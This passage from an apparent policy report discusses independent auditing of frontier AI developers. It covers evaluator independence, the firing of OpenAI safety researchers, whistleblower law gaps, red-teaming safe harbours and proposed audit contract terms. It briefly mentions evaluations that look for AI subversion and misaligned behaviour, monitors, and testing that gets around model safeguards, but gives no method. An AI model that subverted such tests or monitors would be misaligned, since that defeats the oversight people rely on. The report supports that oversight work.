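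The hope of future access is probably the most serious of these threats. Transluce has avoided dependence on fees by refusing payment, but it plans a larger assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, and the details are not yet agreed. METR likewise has only a preliminary agreement for its next assessment of OpenAI's monitors. Both will therefore be writing about OpenAI while they wait for it to settle the terms of more work. Another invitation gives an evaluator data it can't get elsewhere and may also help it attract donors and staff.

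As in Gujarat, the remedy would be to take the choice of evaluator away from the company under review. A regulator could appoint the evaluator and forbid the developer from ending the placement over an unfavourable report. Apollo and Transluce have instead secured the right to tell the public about restrictions on their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency", and Meinke's complaint shows that it is willing to criticise OpenAI openly. But Chen's response shows that public criticism can strain Apollo's relations with OpenAI, which decides what Apollo sees next.

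### Audits or evaluations

Faisal's headline called Apollo's pilot a "safety audit", though an audit checks something against criteria set beforehand. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes close to this by proposing that developers state safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. It borrows many of its principles from auditing in other industries, and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings do not affect development decisions.

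Apollo's work at OpenAI is the most like an audit, because it starts from four stated claims and ends in public reports. To make it an audit, OpenAI and Apollo would need to agree in advance on what evidence would disprove each claim. For example, the claim that "Strong tests do not bring out subversion" is hard to check until someone defines a strong test. Apollo would also need enough access to reach a conclusion on each claim.

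METR's work at OpenAI is an evaluation, since it searches for misaligned behaviour without a fixed standard for how much would be acceptable. METR's November report on Anthropic was also mainly an evaluation, of how much AI was speeding up research. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to auditing, because they compare the company's written conclusions with evidence. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's tests, which is part of what an auditor of OpenAI would need to do.

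Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it should not later audit the training it helped to correct.

Some evaluators can examine training records and question staff, so their access is in some ways as deep as the second of the four proposed assurance levels requires. However, their work covers only selected questions, almost all about safety. An evaluator could test Heron, find no misaligned behaviour, and still not know whether a thief could copy its weights, whether it treats job applicants fairly, or whether the release committee followed its own rule.

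Anthropic and OpenAI both present their embedded evaluators as part of keeping their promises under the White House accord. But each is due to hire an external auditor by December 31, and these pilots alone would not meet that commitment if "auditor" has its ordinary meaning.

Embedded evaluators could still supply much of the evidence for an audit. At Larkfield, one might save the original score sheet for Heron 2, and a separate auditor could then decide whether the company had followed its rule. The auditor would need the unredacted evidence and a way to get it without needing Larkfield's permission.

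## Retaliation against people who report or test

An auditor can learn some things about Larkfield only from its employees, who are unlikely to talk if they could be fired for it. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed the *Journal*'s report that the three were accused of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

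### What OpenAI and the researchers say

OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was. A week later, the researchers published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company, and each described the dismissal on social media.

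| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies in force at the time. |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers. |
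| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes. |

Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing and gave him no details of what he had done wrong. Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site. They mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

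OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). METR declined to comment. Forlini notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that OpenAI itself did not link the dismissals to METR.

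Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he could still have told it something he was not allowed to share. Wang's explanation has nothing to do with METR, so the early reports may have described at most two of the three cases. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the researchers disclosed, which rule forbade it, or whether managers had tolerated the same conduct before. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI retaliated or whether the dismissals were fair.

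OpenAI and the researchers also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the three researchers broke "clear policies". The researchers reply that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was still writing its policies during the work. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and a research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. That agreement suggests the policies may not have been clear, although OpenAI could answer that they were clear enough to forbid what the three did.

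Even a justified dismissal can damage an audit. Suppose three people at Larkfield know that a manager cut Heron 2's count of dangerous answers from seven to four, and each has a 20% chance of telling the auditor, independently of the others. The auditor then has a 49% chance of hearing from at least one of them (1 − 0.8³). If an unexplained dismissal lowers each person's chance of speaking to 5%, the auditor's chance falls to 14% (1 − 0.95³).

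The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end or narrow METR's work. OpenAI invited METR to return in November, so their worst fear did not come true. But OpenAI limits which employees Apollo's evaluators may talk to freely. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could settle much of the argument by having an outside lawyer read the investigation file and publish a conclusion that leaves out confidential information.

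### The agreements of 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz recounts Aschenbrenner's version, in which the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months before. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not also written a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

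In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused anyway. Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

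An agreement like that affects audits long before anyone leaves. An engineer who expects to resign next year and to need the company's goodwill when selling shares has a reason to give an auditor careful, uninformative answers now.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The laws that followed mostly protect reports to managers and officials but leave out reports to the independent organisation, which is the closest of the three to an auditor.

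### Who needs protection

The employees in these disputes are only one of four groups that a company might punish for an honest finding:

- **Larkfield's staff** can lose their jobs, raises or shares for speaking to an auditor.
- **The auditor's staff** can suffer if their employer puts the client first, as happened to Carl Bass at Andersen.
- **The audit firm** can lose its access to Larkfield's records, its contract or the next year's work.
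- **Uninvited researchers**, who test Heron without an agreement, can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit.

A rule that protects one of these groups may not protect the others. For example, Larkfield could promise never to dismiss an engineer for talking to the auditor and still replace the auditor.

### What whistleblower laws cover

Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's Act is the most relevant American provision because it belongs to the only state law that requires independent audits of frontier developers. It applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to need an audit, and protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report reveals either a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial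 danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

The developer may not punish that employee for giving the information to the state's emergency management agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. The list does not include outside auditors, so Section 20 would protect an engineer who told the Attorney General about the changed count but not one who told the auditor, even though the same Act requires Larkfield to hire an auditor.

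Adding auditors to the list would leave another gap, because whistleblower laws protect people who allege a danger or a breach. Auditors mostly need answers to ordinary questions, such as which version of Heron the staff tested or who attended a meeting. An engineer who answers these questions is not alleging a danger or a breach and may not suspect one. An audit law therefore also needs to protect people who cooperate with auditors.

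Enforcement of Section 20 is also weak. Retaliation is not among the violations that can lead to a civil penalty under the Act, and the Act states that it creates no private right to sue. An employee would have to rely on Illinois' general Whistleblower Act, which remains in force and allows lawsuits. That older law also covers employees outside the safety team and might cover some reports to a contractor such as the audit firm.

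The Act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts from public-records requests any employee report "made under Section 30", but Section 30 only covers how the Act fits with other laws. Legislators presumably meant Section 20. Other exemptions may still keep these reports private, but employees should be able to be sure of that before deciding whether to come forward.

Section 20 gives employees of large developers a way to report anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the person who reported a monthly update and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director a report accuses. A channel like this could have helped at Enron if it had also covered Andersen's staff.

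California's SB 53 covers much the same employees and recipients, and it gives employees a stronger position in court. An employee can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This rule matters because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives. But SB 53 would probably not have protected anything Korbak told METR, because METR is neither an official nor a superior.

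Under AB 1405, a registered auditor may not stop an employee from whistleblowing or retaliate afterwards, according to CalMatters' summary of the law. An auditor that does so can lose its registration. The law does not protect the audit firm from its client, Larkfield. If Larkfield threatened to leave unless the firm removed a difficult auditor, the firm would have to choose between keeping its client and meeting its duty to its employee.

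The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees who report AI dangers or violations of federal law to regulators, to Congress or inside the company. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and no employment contract could waive their rights.

European Union law offers broader protection. Its 2019 whistleblower directive, which also applies to breaches of the AI Act, protects people who work for a company's contractors. It can also protect a firm connected with the person who reported, and it counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. If one of the auditor's employees reported Larkfield to the authorities and Larkfield then cancelled the audit, the audit firm would have a claim. The directive would not help the firm if Larkfield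 waited for the contract to expire.

| Law or bill | Developer's staff | Auditor's staff | Audit firm | Uninvited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Section 20 | Safety staff who report to officials or inside the company | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| California, SB 53 | Much the same, with a stronger right to sue | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| California, AB 1405 | Exposed | Covered against the auditor | Exposed | Exposed |
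| Federal whistleblower bill | Employees and contractors | Unclear | Exposed | Exposed |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covered | Covered | Partly covered | Exposed |

### Researchers without an invitation

None of these laws helps people who test a product from outside, and two disputes over social media show what can happen to them. In 2020 researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. The team published the results through its Ad Observatory project. Facebook told the researchers to stop shortly before that year's presidential election, and in August 2021 it closed their accounts, which also cut off their access to its tools for studying advertisements.

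Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, as its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required. It had some reason to worry, since an academic's app in the Cambridge Analytica scandal had gathered data on as many as 87 million people, most of whom had never used it. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed Ad Observer and judged that it respected privacy. Sam Levine, then at the Commission, wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research.

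In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published reports on hateful posts on the site. X accused the group of collecting posts in breach of the site's terms and of using someone else's login to get data. It sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X appealed.

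The ruling offers researchers only limited reassurance. It relied partly on a California law against lawsuits meant to silence people, and many places have weaker laws or none. It also didn't establish that researchers may ignore a company's ban on automated collection. The group needed lawyers for eight months to win the first round, and a graduate student with an embarrassing result about Heron might not be able to afford that much legal help.

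AI companies have closed accounts too. Reid Southen, a film artist, found in late 2023 that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of scenes from well-known films. Southen says Midjourney banned him after he posted the results, and again when he opened a new account.

#### The safe-harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under a legal safe harbour, Larkfield would not sue a researcher who followed ordinary rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close the researcher's account for the testing. More than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

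The technical promise is harder to keep. A researcher who asks Heron 500 questions about pathogens looks just like someone who wants to grow them, and Larkfield can't let everyone who claims to be doing research continue. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, and that companies explain suspensions and offer an appeal. Some researchers, perhaps including Southen, have no university to vouch for them, so the appeal matters at least as much as the vetting.

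Companies have adopted some protections for people who report or test. Several had already promised not to sue people who reported conventional security flaws, such as a way to break into an account, but those promises often didn't cover reports of a model's dangerous answers. In August 2024 Anthropic began paying invited testers to find ways around its safeguards. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. The EU code's signatories have promised not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who test their models after release.

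These steps mostly protect people whom a company has accepted into a programme, and do less for researchers whose questions the company does not welcome. American law does not fully protect them either. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' terms and control of accounts, and that copyright law could not fix those problems.

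### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to punish some disclosures. Larkfield's staff may know how to get around Heron's filters, where the company's security is weak, and which training methods give it a lead over competitors. An employee who shares such information can't take it back. Even if the employee sends a document to only one trusted colleague, someone outside the company may copy it, or a foreign government may read the colleague's email.

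Confidentiality also makes access possible. OpenAI said it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust", and most employers would agree. If Larkfield expected every document it showed an evaluator to reach the press, it would show evaluators less. Its researchers might also stop writing down their doubts, which would leave auditors with worse records.

People could also abuse the protection for those who talk to auditors. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work might complain to the auditor first and then call the firing retaliation. And a company needs to be able to discipline someone who reads a colleague's private email, whatever the person thinks about safety.

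These arguments support limits on what people may disclose and to whom. They are much weaker reasons to withhold information from a regulator, or from an auditor who has agreed to protect it. American law already makes a similar distinction for trade secrets. Since 2016, a person who reveals one in confidence to a government official, solely to report a suspected violation of law, has been immune from liability under trade-secret law. Confidentiality also does not explain why OpenAI would give an employee no written reasons, since it could share them privately with someone who already knows the secret.

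### Terms for an audit contract

Larkfield and its auditor could close several of these gaps by contract, without waiting for a legislature. Their agreement might include these terms:

1. Any Larkfield employee or contractor may speak privately to the auditor about anything within the scope of the audit. Nobody has to tell Larkfield about the conversation, and no other agreement with Larkfield forbids it.
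2. Larkfield will not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise anyone for an honest communication with the auditor, even if it turns out to be mistaken. If Larkfield dismisses someone within a year of such a communication, it will give written reasons. In a dispute, it must prove to an independent arbitrator that it would have done the same anyway.
3. Larkfield will not end the contract, reduce access or withhold payment because of what the auditor finds. It may end the contract early for a serious breach, such as a leak or a hidden conflict of interest, once the arbitrator agrees that one occurred.
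4. The auditor and its employees may take evidence of a serious danger or a breach of law to the responsible regulator without Larkfield's permission.
5. The auditor will not penalise a member of its team for an honest finding. If Larkfield asks it to remove someone, the report will record the request and the reason.
6. Larkfield may list in advance the material that needs special protection, such as model weights, details useful to a weapon maker, unpublished training methods and customers' data. The auditor may examine this material but not remove it, and may pass it only to the regulator, through a secure channel.
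7. These terms do not protect anyone who gives listed material to a competitor or the public, gains access to records by deception, or knowingly makes a false accusation.
8. Employees of both companies may enforce the terms that protect them.

Clause 8 is necessary because a contract normally binds and benefits only the parties who sign it. Without clause 8, Larkfield's engineers would depend on the auditor to enforce clause 2, and an auditor that wanted more work from Larkfield might not enforce it.

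Suppose the engineer who saw the changed count shows the auditor the original score sheet, and Larkfield dismisses her three months later for "mishandling sensitive information". Under clause 2, she would receive written reasons and could take them to the arbitrator. If she had shown the sheet only to the auditor, Larkfield would struggle to defend the dismissal. If she had also sent a friend at a rival company a description of Heron 2's training methods, clause 7 would apply and Larkfield would probably win. The arbitrator could read the secret documents in private, so neither side would have to argue the case publicly.

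Clause 4 needs a competent regulator whose staff are allowed to read the reports they receive. Legislation would also make the clause more secure in Illinois. The Illinois Act lets developers impose "confidentiality requirements" on auditors and makes no exception for reports to the state. The state must also create a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. An auditor's employee could use it, but nothing in the Act stops Larkfield from treating that report as a breach of confidence.

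The contract can't protect researchers who haven't signed it. To protect them, Larkfield would have to write both safe harbours into its terms of service and name a person to hear appeals against account suspensions.

It also can't make Larkfield hire the same firm again. A term of about three years would only delay the problem, because the auditor would still want to be rehired when it ended. Financial regulation offers a partial remedy. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must tell the public within four business days and describe any significant disagreements from about the past two years. It must also file a letter from the departing auditor stating whether the auditor agrees with that account. Under a similar rule, Larkfield could still replace an auditor who had found the changed count, but anyone deciding whether to trust the next report would know about the disagreement.
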